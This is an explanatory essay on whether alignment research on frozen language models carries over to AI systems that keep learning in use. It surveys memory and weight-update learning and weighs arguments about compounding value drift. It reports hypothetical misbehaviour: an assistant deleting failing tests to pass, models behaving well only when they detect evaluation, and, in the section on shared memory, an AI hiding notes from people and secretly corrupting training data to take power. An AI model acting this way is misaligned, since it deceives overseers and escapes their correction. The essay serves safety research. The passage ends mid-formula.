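# Does alignment research on fixed models carry over to AI systems that keep learning?

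## What a fixed model is, what a learning system is, and what could carry over

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep learning while people use it, ideally without losing the abilities it already had. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly lack this ability, in the sense that their developers train them and then release a version whose internal numbers no longer change. Alignment research, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, has developed around such fixed models. Researchers test them, examine their internals and train modified copies of them, while the original stays the same.

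Many researchers expect future AI systems to keep learning while in use, but they disagree about how much existing alignment research would still apply. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "learning" and "carrying over".

### How developers make and release a model

A language model takes in text and estimates what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, divides that training into pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment.

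In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of books, websites and papers, and the model has to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. A single number, the loss, measures how badly it does:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the passage, and P is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A token assigned a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one assigned 1% adds about 4.6. Training lowers the loss. The trained model continues any text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

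In fine-tuning, developers show the model pairs of instructions and good responses, and train it on the responses with much the same loss as in pretraining. In the alignment stage, they train it on people's preferences between answers. One common technique, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. A clipping term removes the incentive to move far from the previous version in one step. Another technique, direct preference optimisation, skips the second model and trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning and alignment together are called post-training, which produces much of what makes an assistant polite or unwilling to help with a crime.

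The developer then stops training the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The later steps depend on freezing. An outside body such as a government AI safety institute can test the model for dangerous capabilities because users will get the same model. Developers improve their models after release in separate rounds, in which they collect feedback, train a new version, test it, and replace the old one.

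Evaluators test a fixed model by running benchmarks of single questions, holding long conversations with it, giving it tasks to carry out with software tools, and trying to provoke it into harmful behaviour (red-teaming). They often test altered copies as well, such as one without harmlessness training, to see what the model could do if someone removed that training. Other researchers study the weights directly, for example to identify the internal structures that produce a behaviour such as refusing a request (interpretability). Developers also build monitors that check a model's outputs or written reasoning while it is in use, and they tune those monitors on the version they tested.

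All of this evidence applies to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating released models, says a released model comes with a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests, and sometimes an external sign-off, all specific to those weights. The paper therefore treats the loss of certification, ahead of computing time, as the main drawback of letting a released model learn.

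### The rule that changes the weights

Pretraining and post-training use different data and different losses, but they change the weights in basically the same way, by gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

θₜ is all the weights after t steps, and θₜ₊₁ is the weights after one more. L is the loss on the current batch of data. The gradient, ∇L(θₜ), has one entry per weight, which gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient entry is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. In practice, developers use refinements that scale the step separately for each weight, but the basic rule is the same.

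The rule needs somewhere to begin, and that is θ₀, the starting weights. After n steps the weights are the starting weights minus the sum of all the steps:

θₙ = θ₀ − η [∇L₀(θ₀) + ∇L₁(θ₁) + … + ∇Lₙ₋₁(θₙ₋₁)]

Here Lₖ is the loss on the batch of data at step k. The starting weights are the first term in this formula, and they also affect each gradient, because the gradient depends on the current weights. Two models that train on identical data from different starting weights therefore take different steps.

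In pretraining, θ₀ is a set of random numbers, and in post-training it is the pretrained model. Freezing a model means no longer applying the rule. If a system kept applying the rule after release, θ₀ would be the model that evaluators had tested, and the data would come from use.

### What changes when a system learns in use

Systems can learn after release by changing their weights, but this is currently the rarest way. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of learning by where the system stores what it has learned: in the current context, in external storage, or in its weights. For example, if a firm's programmers store every sum of money as a whole number of cents, a coding assistant could keep that convention in its current context, in a saved note, or in its weights.

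At the first level, a programmer asks for a function that adds up an invoice, and the assistant writes one that uses decimal amounts. She tells it the rule is to use cents, and it does so for the rest of the session. Her correction is in the context window, the text the model processes before each reply. The model's weights are unchanged, but they produce a different answer because the input is different. When she opens a new session the next morning, the correction is no longer in the context window, and the assistant uses decimals again.

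At the second level, which is text memory, the assistant learns by keeping notes that the model consults, and the weights don't change. It saves a line such as "store money as integer cents" to a file, and the software places that file in the context window whenever a session starts. The rule then lasts beyond the session and can reach every programmer who shares the file. Anyone at the firm can open the file, see what the assistant has picked up, and correct or delete it. The weakness of text memory is that the notes need upkeep. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, notes that retrieval from stored documents gets worse as tasks and conversations lengthen, because stale and low-quality entries accumulate.

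At the third level, the firm's programmers accept some of the assistant's suggestions and reject others, and software turns those reactions into a training signal that the update rule uses to change the weights. After enough updates, the assistant writes amounts in cents without a note or reminder, so there is no line to delete. According to the Oxford Martin initiative, a developer can remove a bad document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The same weights also hold everything else the model can do, including its refusals, and training on something new can sharply lower performance on older tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

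Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all three levels with one formula, in which a system's answer is drawn from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the user's query and z is the system's internal state. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same query gives the same distribution of answers for every user, every day. At the first level z includes the conversation so far, at the second the stored notes, and at the third the weights themselves. Real systems mix the levels, and learning at the second or third can happen separately for each user or in one copy that all users share.

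Authors define fixed and learning systems differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen only if it learns at none of the levels. The Oxford Martin initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and leaves out memory. Definitions between these two are more useful for asking what carries over. A fixed model is one whose weights do not change after release, and a learning system is one whose later behaviour is lastingly changed by what happens to it in use. On these definitions, a fixed model with a notes file is part of a learning system. A chatbot that forgets everything when the session closes is not a learning system, though a session that runs for weeks is a borderline case. Drift is the growing difference in behaviour or values between a learning system and the tested model, and it can arise through notes as well as weights.

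### Findings, methods and the trained model

A fact, a procedure or an object from research on fixed models could carry over to systems that keep learning, and one of these may carry over when another does not.

A finding is a fact about particular models. Suppose evaluators report that the coding assistant refuses to write malware in nearly all of their tests. If the assistant then learns through text memory, its weights stay the same, so a finding about them, such as which internal structures take part in refusing, still applies. But the evaluators measured refusals with an empty notes file, and nobody has measured the refusal rate with six months of notes in the input. If the assistant learns through weight updates instead, both the refusal rate and the finding about internal structures need checking again.

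Some findings are evidence of how training changes models in general. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite emergent misalignment, in which models that researchers fine-tuned on specific kinds of bad behaviour then behaved badly in unrelated situations. This finding could still hold after many updates to any one model, even if that model's behaviour changed, provided that learning in use works like the training in the experiment.

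A method is a procedure that researchers can run again on a new model: a red-teaming protocol, a way of training on preferences, a recipe for building a monitor. Methods don't go out of date the way test results do, but they can become too expensive or rest on an assumption that no longer holds. Retesting the coding assistant once a year is routine, but retesting a separate copy for each of ten thousand firms after every update is not. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard a full test after each step of learning as ideal but infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user, so they propose evaluating whole trajectories instead.

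The third candidate is the trained model itself. The dispositions it gained in post-training are present in θ₀ when learning in use begins. If they persist, alignment work on the tested model carries over directly, because the later system descends from that model. This could happen even if every published figure about the tested model is out of date. For example, the assistant might score differently on each benchmark after a year and still refuse to write malware. The dispositions could also fade while the methods remain sound, and evaluators could then measure the decline well without having prevented it.

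### What companies deploy as of December 2026

Learning at the second level is common. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. A year later it added a background process that reads past conversations and writes its own summary of the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) announced a new version of that process, built for hundreds of millions of users. The new version updates entries as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Users can review and correct the summary.

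Coding assistants work much like the invented one above. According to *How Claude remembers your project*, in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, each session begins with a fresh context window. Knowledge carries over between sessions in files of instructions that the programmer writes and notes that Claude writes itself from the programmer's corrections and preferences. The model treats both as context, so a note about cents makes the model likely to use cents but doesn't guarantee it. A firm that wants to block an action outright needs a separate mechanism. Skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task, belong to the same level.

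Learning by changing the weights is much rarer. *Learning on the Job*, a paper from July 2026, describes today's agents as built on models whose weights rarely or never change over the system's life. According to the paper, updating the weights requires training infrastructure, risks forgetting, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety testing each time. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appears to have announced a flagship model whose weights change from use.

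The clearest exception comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. By the company's own figures, the gains were modest. In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

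Composer is a learning system by the definition above, because use has a lasting effect on its later behaviour. But Cursor checks each version before users receive it, so the product is more a quick succession of tested models than a single model that drifts between tests. The post describes those checks as a guard against regressions, names only a coding benchmark and doesn't mention safety evaluations. Composer also learns from all users together, so one firm's rule about cents would hardly affect it, and Cursor says it is still exploring how to tailor the model to particular organisations. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the later Composer 2.5 as a rival on coding to the leading models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By Cursor's account, that version starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

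Smaller businesses sell something similar. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, sells a platform that retrains a customer's copy of an open model on feedback from the customer's applications. Its clients include Harvey, which uses the platform to analyze contracts, and the chip maker Nvidia.

Two research results from the autumn of 2026 drew headlines about models that improve themselves, but neither describes a product. Google researchers published a method with a "sleep" phase, in which a model stops taking input, moves what it learned in use into newly unlocked weights, and then trains on examples it generates itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* says that the method runs within a fixed architecture under rules that people set, and that its release in Google's products is only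 a possibility. In a preprint from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities, an open model edited its own weights and raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best case. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that every session started again from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one.

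In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (June 2026) tried to measure how well widely used AI systems learn, using tasks from six fields, including software engineering and disease outbreak forecasting. Each task is a sequence of problems that share a hidden pattern. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, and it scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, the database's layout changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

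To separate learning from general ability, the benchmark runs every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. The normalised gain is the average score with experience minus the fresh-start average, divided by the maximum score minus the fresh-start average. If the maximum is 1.00, a system that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

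The best result was almost exactly that, at 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context window. The same model with a notepad it maintained itself reached 18.2%. ACE, a system that updates a "playbook" after each problem, reached 8.6% and cost the most to run. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. Their scores support this for the playbook, and for the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scored higher than the plain history, at 9.4% against 6.2%. With GPT-5.4, a memory system named Mem0 gained 20.2% against 20.1% for the plain history. The margins of error on many of the scores overlap.

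The errors are more informative than the ranking. Systems held on to wrong early beliefs despite feedback, generalised wrongly from a few cases, and kept using outdated notes. On a task that required inference across epidemiological studies, they barely learned. The coding assistant with its notes file would be prone to the same errors, for instance if the firm switched from cents to another format and the old line stayed in the file. The sequences were only tens of problems long, far short of months of work. The benchmark tested only learning through context and stored text, and has no results yet for systems that update their weights.

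## The case that research on fixed models carries over

Herd (2025) argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that language models that remember what happens to them may end up with different values from the ones their developers gave them. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Herd expected developers to give agents lasting memory because an agent that learns on the job is worth more than one that starts afresh each day. He worried that an agent might, for example, conclude in the middle of a task that "people" includes certain animals or AIs, and save that conclusion. Its trained aim of being helpful, harmless and honest towards people would then extend to those animals or AIs, though nobody had retrained it.

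A commenter, plex, called the post accurate and predicted that, partly for this reason, most present alignment work would "fall apart with future systems". Herd disagreed, replying that learning agents "still have an LLM at their heart", so aligning that model is still important. He thought that training on human or AI feedback, interpretability, behavioural tests and control (measures that limit the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned) would stay relevant. He also thought this work probably left a gap.

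Herd gave his reason in a single sentence. Other researchers have given fuller reasons, which amount to three arguments. The learning-rule argument is that a system learning in use changes by gradient descent, just as it did in training. The starting-point argument is that the system begins as a model researchers have already studied. The methods argument is that researchers can rerun their procedures on each new version, even after the old results are out of date. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

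### More of the same training

The learning-rule argument has two premises. First, a system that learns by updating its weights uses gradient descent, the same rule that originally set them. Second, researchers' knowledge of generalisation, meaning how training on some examples changes behaviour on others, comes from applying gradient descent to models of the same kind. If both are true, that knowledge also applies to what a system learns during use, as long as researchers have a fair idea of the data it learns from.

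The argument is most persuasive when learning in use looks like a fine-tuning experiment, in which researchers train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples and test it on something unrelated. A coding assistant that learns from one firm's programmers goes through the same further training, except that the examples come from work.

Nora Belrose defended a version of this argument in 2023. She and Quintin Pope had written an essay, *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued partly that researchers can experiment on an AI much more freely than on a person. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that AI that works like a brain would learn continuously from its own experience, so experiments on it would become invalid, or at least open to question, as soon as it did anything, even read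 a newspaper.

Belrose, speaking for herself and not for Pope, replied in the comments that researchers can include online learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. Byrnes had in mind a test of one set of weights, which no longer exists after the newspaper. Belrose's experiment would instead test the procedure that turns starting weights and a stream of experience into new weights. That procedure can stay the same for years while the weights change daily, so results about it stay relevant as long as the experiences in the experiment resemble those the AI has in use.

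She also argued that the burden of proof is on critics. She conceded that online learning is less stable than training on a fixed dataset, but said the instability damages an AI's abilities as well as its alignment. Critics therefore need a specific reason to expect much more damage to alignment, of a kind that developers would miss in training and evaluation. This is a good answer to worries about a system that breaks down, because users would complain, but it is weaker where learning makes the system better at its job and worse in other ways. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post about agents that learn in use, compares them with human workers, who can become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour and often become better at manipulation when they work in sales. An AI that changed in these ways would seem to be improving by its employer's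 measures.

Belrose said her argument would apply even to AI unlike a language model, as long as developers used "white-box optimization", meaning that they adjust the AI's internal connections directly, as gradient descent does, instead of offering it incentives or writing it instructions. Text memory doesn't meet that condition, so the learning-rule argument doesn't apply to the most common form of learning in use. Belrose thought that even developers who relied on prompts alone would be better placed than people trying to control other people, because they could run many controlled experiments. This second argument supports experimenting, and it would hold under any learning rule.

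Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), rests on a similar but looser premise. It focuses on abilities that models gain "through learning via gradient descent". It assumes that the current paradigm will continue, meaning that developers will keep scaling up computing power and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding more efficient algorithms. The paper's reasons are the paradigm's record so far, the lack of any obviously insurmountable barrier over the next five years or so, and the lack of a similarly promising alternative.

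That assumption covers more than gradient descent. In the interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan (2025) asked whether gradient descent was a crucial part of the paradigm. Albanie, who co-wrote the paper, called the assumption quite loose and said that evolutionary algorithms, which improve a system by trial and selection, would in some sense fit it too, but that copying human brains into computers would not. Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research directions.

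The learning-rule argument needs a more specific assumption than general continuity with current methods. An AI that changed its weights by evolutionary search would still belong to DeepMind's paradigm, but we couldn't assume that results from fine-tuning applied to it. Shah and colleagues give reasons to expect that future AI will come from familiar methods. They don't argue, however, that results on fixed models hold for a system that learns in use. They list online training after deployment among the techniques for making a model behave well in unfamiliar situations, so they regard some learning after release as a safety measure.

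If the learning-rule argument is right, the same data should have the same side effects whoever supplies it. If a firm's programmers keep approving insecure code and the assistant learns from their approvals, it should pick up the same bad habits in unrelated areas as a copy that researchers fine-tune on the same code. A remedy that works on the copy should also work on the assistant. The argument would be weaker if some changes appeared only when data arrives in order over months and the system's own behaviour affects what data comes next. The laboratory results would then come from a different situation, even though the learning rule would still be gradient descent.

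Even if the argument is right, learning in use could still go badly. Emergent misalignment and catastrophic forgetting are both known results of gradient descent, so they carry over too. In a comment under Byrnes's post, Sam Marks disputed much of Pope and Belrose's essay but agreed that gradient descent probably makes it harder for a model to hold on to thinking that doesn't help it earn reward in training. That makes hidden aims less likely to survive in the laboratory, but in a model that keeps learning in use, the same effect might also wear away good habits that the work seldom calls for, such as refusing to write malware.

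### A known place to start

The starting-point argument has two premises. The first is that a learning system starts with the weights of the tested model, θ₀. A system that learns only by adding notes to a text memory keeps those weights throughout. The second is that a single update or note changes behaviour only a little. If both are true, evaluators know almost exactly how the system behaves at the beginning, and can describe its later behaviour as a change from there. Herd's remark about the model at the heart of a learning agent is a short version of this argument.

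A little arithmetic shows how much the argument provides. Let r₀ be the share of malware requests that the tested model refuses, and let d be the most that any one update changes that share. After n updates, the new share rₙ satisfies

rₙ ≥ r₀ − n·d

If r₀ is 98% and d is 0.1 percentage points, the system still refuses at least 97% of requests after 10 updates. After 300 updates the formula guarantees only 68%, and after 980 it guarantees nothing. The actual refusal rate may be much higher, since updates can cancel out. The formula assumes that d stays the same as the system changes, but researchers who expect drift to compound reject that assumption. Evaluators who retest the system after 300 updates can use the result as a new r₀ and count updates from there.

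If a system starts from a known model, developers can also return it to that model. Belrose listed the ability to "roll it back to a previous state" among the kinds of control that developers have over an AI's reasoning. If the system learns through notes, its owner can delete them. Either way, the system loses what it has learned, so a firm that depends on a year of learning may be slow to do this.

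It is less clear how much researchers can learn about a system a year later from its starting point. Herd expected that an agent reflecting on its own values might settle into a stable set of them. He thought the result might depend heavily on the path the agent took, or might be quite predictable if researchers could describe the starting model well enough. If the path matters most, studying the starting model won't help researchers much in predicting the later system.

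Character training, which aims to give a model stable traits and values, could make the model's starting point matter more as it keeps learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that character training will improve until even a lot of fine-tuning cannot easily override the assistant's character. The post also suggests that a company could give the model a little extra character training each day before redeploying it. The argument that research on fixed models carries over relies heavily on these hopes about future training.

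If the starting-point argument is right, the less a system has learned, the more it should behave like the tested model. Two firms' assistants that began as the same model should also resemble each other more than they resemble a competitor's. The argument would be wrong if a short period of ordinary use could greatly change behaviour unrelated to that use. It would be wrong for older systems if, after a year, the tested model's results predicted a system's behaviour no better than some other model's results did.

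The argument offers no reassurance if the tested model was bad to begin with. Herd makes this point about *AI 2027*, an AI disaster scenario published in 2025, in which online learning hardly matters because the AI is misaligned from the start. A well-behaved model also doesn't guarantee a well-behaved system. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, in which attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks that Claude carried out without seeing the purpose. The post is about new architectures and systems made of many models, and doesn't discuss learning in use, but a growing notes file also changes the system around a model whose weights stay the same.

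Some well-known claims about continuity sound like the starting-point argument but concern a series of models. Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, though progress may be very fast in calendar time. Under this assumption, developers can try their safety methods on each model and find the flaws before a much more capable one arrives. Pope and Belrose wrote that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this could go on indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter under Byrnes's post, replied that this works if each generation can make the next one strongly aligned, but doesn't clearly work if people can only keep the next generation from causing a catastrophe while getting useful work out of it. In both claims, every step is a new model that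 developers can test before release, whereas a system that learns in use has no pause for testing unless somebody adds one.

Shah and colleagues say their plan doesn't directly address goal drift. They accept that a model able to learn enough within its context could change so much that it lost any safety that came from training. They postponed the problem because this kind of learning looked too weak in early 2025, citing the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were easy for people and hard for AI. That evidence is now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the original version of the puzzles. Solving puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals will drift, but this result removes one reason for postponing the question. They also argued that current architectures give up some capacity for long step-by-step reasoning for faster training,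 and that reason still stands.

They also didn't expect AI systems to edit their own weights, and left the risks of that to later research. The preprint from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has since described an open model doing so, though every session started from the original weights.

### Procedures that researchers can run again

A snapshot of a learning system is a fixed model. At any moment the system consists of weights and perhaps some notes, and researchers can copy both and study the copy while the original keeps learning. Their findings describe that copy and may soon be out of date. But the same methods for auditing a model, examining its internals and training it can be used on any later snapshot. According to the methods argument, they therefore stay useful even if every published result goes out of date.

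Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has set out the fullest case for developing methods on current models to use on later ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes the team's move from trying to understand models completely to work it can check on today's models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that because researchers can't study future models directly, they should choose a task on a current model that stands in for the real goal and use it to find out which methods work.

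The team's main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with this awareness and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda's team thinks work like this is one of the best ways to predict which methods will suppress test awareness in future models.

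The researchers derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, did not outperform this method. Its simplicity would be an advantage with a system that changes every few hours, because researchers could derive the pattern again for each version.

But the example also shows how reusing a method can go wrong. Anthropic's tests ran normally on Sonnet 4.5 but gave a misleading answer, and it took a different method to correct it. Nanda's team warns of a similar problem with stand-in tasks, where a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

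The team again argues for continuity in general, across future models that will differ from today's in many ways. Applying this argument to a learning system requires the further assumption that a method that works on a newly trained model will still work on it after months of use. Shah and colleagues come closest to saying so. After setting goal drift aside, they write that they expect many of their techniques "can be extended to cover this setting", but they don't say how.

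Some of those techniques look easy to extend. A monitor checks a system's outputs, and it can still do so after the model changes. Amplified oversight is harder to extend. In one form, copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to help a human evaluate them, so if the model keeps learning, the critics change along with the answers.

Chan's conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) takes the opposite view. She argues that much of AI evaluation and alignment "goes out the window" when models become dynamic, because researchers built many of the techniques for static models. An updated version of the talk with the same title (2026) extends the claim to AI safety.

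Chan is talking about techniques, so she is disputing the methods argument directly. Her opening examples are model cards (the reports developers publish about a model) and training on human feedback. A model card is mostly a set of findings, and the methods argument already allows for findings to go out of date. Training on human feedback is a procedure that a developer can repeat, much as Cursor does every few hours with its users' reactions. The remaining dispute is whether the procedure still works if later learning can undo the result.

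If the methods argument is right, a procedure for finding planted faults should find about as many after a model has been learning for six months as it did in the model originally tested, perhaps with some adjustment. A method would be evidence against the argument if its accuracy kept falling as the system learned, however researchers adjusted it. The argument may hold for monitoring but fail for some kinds of interpretability.

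Even a method that works perfectly describes only the model version researchers ran it on. After the next update, they need the starting-point argument to apply their result to the system people are using.

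## The case that drift compounds

The starting-point argument depends on each update changing a system's behaviour only a little. Critics can accept this and still reject the conclusion, because they think small changes compound. A system that has changed a little interprets its next experience differently, saves different lessons from it, and may influence what later copies of itself learn.

Herd is one of these critics. Samuel Knoche extended Herd's argument to weight updates, and Alex Mallen looked at memory that many copies share. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of six posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, sets out the fullest version of the argument. Herd co-wrote that series, Knoche recommends Herd's post and Mallen cites it, so the agreement among these four sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

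### New beliefs and shifting concepts

An agent that learns on the job saves conclusions so that they can affect what it does later. Herd notes that most such conclusions only help the agent pursue its goals more effectively, but a few change what the goals cover. His main example is an agent that starts to count some animals or AIs as people. He compares this agent to a child who becomes a vegetarian after realising that meat comes from killing animals. The child may already have cared about animals, and the new fact led her to apply that concern to what she eats.

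Some people remember finding out that lying could get them what they wanted. A coding assistant might make a similar discovery if deleting a failing test satisfied a programmer as well as fixing the bug did. The note it saved about this would look like any other tip about the job. Herd would like developers to block the learning that shifts alignment, but he doubts they can neatly separate it from the learning that makes the agent useful.

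Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) applies the idea to weights. Safety training teaches a model how to respond to deception or harm, as the model represents those concepts at the time. Knoche argues that if later learning moves the boundaries of the concepts, the same training can produce different behaviour. Suppose the assistant that refuses to write malware goes to work for a security firm, whose staff write programs that break into computers to test them. The assistant may come to class such programs as ordinary tools and see a request it once refused as routine work. It would still refuse anything it classed as malware, and it could truthfully say so if an evaluator asked.

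Herd commented under Knoche's post that he had become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, though still not very. Neither offered much evidence that these shifts happen. Herd mentioned conversations in which ChatGPT claims to be self-aware and to want to survive, which some people have blamed on its memory feature, but he hadn't studied such reports closely or tried to reproduce them. He also pointed out that researchers could test the idea without waiting for competent agents, by giving a simple agent memory and letting it act in a text-based virtual world.

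### Lessons that nobody chose

During post-training, developers choose what the model learns from. They can remove a task that turns out to reward cheating and mix in enough alignment data to keep the model's behaviour steady. A system that keeps learning in use learns from the work it is given. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 series, describes this as another round of post-training with a new objective, doing well at whatever work the customer assigns. Over time, the system should become more like an agent that scores well at that work.

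Safety training now comes near the end of training, but a system that learns on the job keeps changing afterward, and that later learning can undo the safety training.

The post acknowledges that not every job will reward bad behaviour, but it cites one experiment that arguably rewarded it. Researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing, so improving at the task meant improving at concealment. Developers might not foresee other problems even if they read the job's records, because models sometimes pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. The post also suggests that work lasting for weeks could push a system towards planning for distant outcomes, which matters more if its goals have already started to drift.

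### Conclusions that last

A system could also change its values by thinking about them. In what AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is a person who starts from common-sense morality and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. Most people would welcome some results of this process, such as concern for animals, but would be horrified by others, such as mass murder to end all suffering.

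Ordinary work could start this drift. An assistant that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it may settle them by ranking one above the others. A change in its beliefs about the world could also cause drift. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity. He went on to argue that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. A model that values conscious welfare might similarly decide that consciousness is an illusion, and then care about something else, or about nothing.

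A learning system can save such a conclusion and begin its next reflection from there.

One reply is that an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post answers that planning involves judging subgoals, so a capable agent will be used to questioning goals of some kind. It concedes that the agent might never question its highest-level motives. But developers may invite the agent to question those too. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic hopes that Claude will reflect on those values and endorse them. Such reflection could make good values more stable, so it might reduce drift instead of causing it.

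Of the people in the field who received an early draft of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* with a list of questions, nine allowed the research team to publish their answers. Eight of the nine expected language-model agents that keep learning to reflect on their goals. Seven answered a further question about early transformative systems of this kind (roughly, AI that can do most people's jobs), and only three of them expected reflection to cause significant drift. One respondent thought that reflection was most likely where an agent's goals gave no clear answer, and that an agent with a single dominant goal would have less reason to end up with a different one. The team called the survey "fairly low-effort", and Mallen was among the respondents. Still, the respondents know the argument well, and nearly all of them expected agents to reflect but disagreed about whether this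 would change much.

### Values that spread between copies

Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that a rare value can spread through a system that runs as many copies with a shared memory. One copy, in an unusual situation, might come to want lasting influence over the world. Most values give a copy little reason to care what later copies want, but this one does, because later copies that share it will help bring about what the first one wanted. So the copy would leave a note, or otherwise influence what later copies learn, and the rare value would become common. Mallen thinks that many long-term values of this kind are dangerous.

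His example is an AI that dislikes something about how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Most of the time it only swaps meaningless filler text for text it finds more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note about the issue in a memory bank that people can't read, so that later copies will care more. Eventually, the concern might become strong enough for the system to try to take power over the company, for example by secretly corrupting the data it uses to train future models. Tests before release could miss this, because the model rarely or never had the disposition when it was tested.

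Mallen counts shared codebases and workplace chat as channels, as well as purpose-built memory. But he doesn't think every kind of learning during use opens a channel. If people's feedback decides which behaviour training reinforces, a copy has no obvious way to pass on a message. Cursor's Composer learns from users' reactions in much this way, so the argument applies less to it than to an ordinary shared notes file.

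Mallen calls the risk "currently speculative" and says he has seen no clear example of it. The 2026 series cites a partial example from Adele Lopez, who has described chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts online. Other people can then use those prompts to bring out the same persona. These personas depend on people to spread the prompts, which a shared memory would make unnecessary.

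*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* also describes how the mechanisms might work together. Learning on the job could give an agent a bad goal that appears only in certain situations. Reflection could turn that into a goal that lasts beyond the task, and shared memory could then pass it to other copies.

### What "compounding" means

Drift can grow in several ways, only some of which compound. A simple model helps separate them. The model and its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real learning system.

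Let Dₙ be a system's drift after n updates, on a scale where the tested model is at 0 and the system becomes dangerous at 1. Then

Dₙ₊₁ = (1 − k) Dₙ + m + s·zₙ

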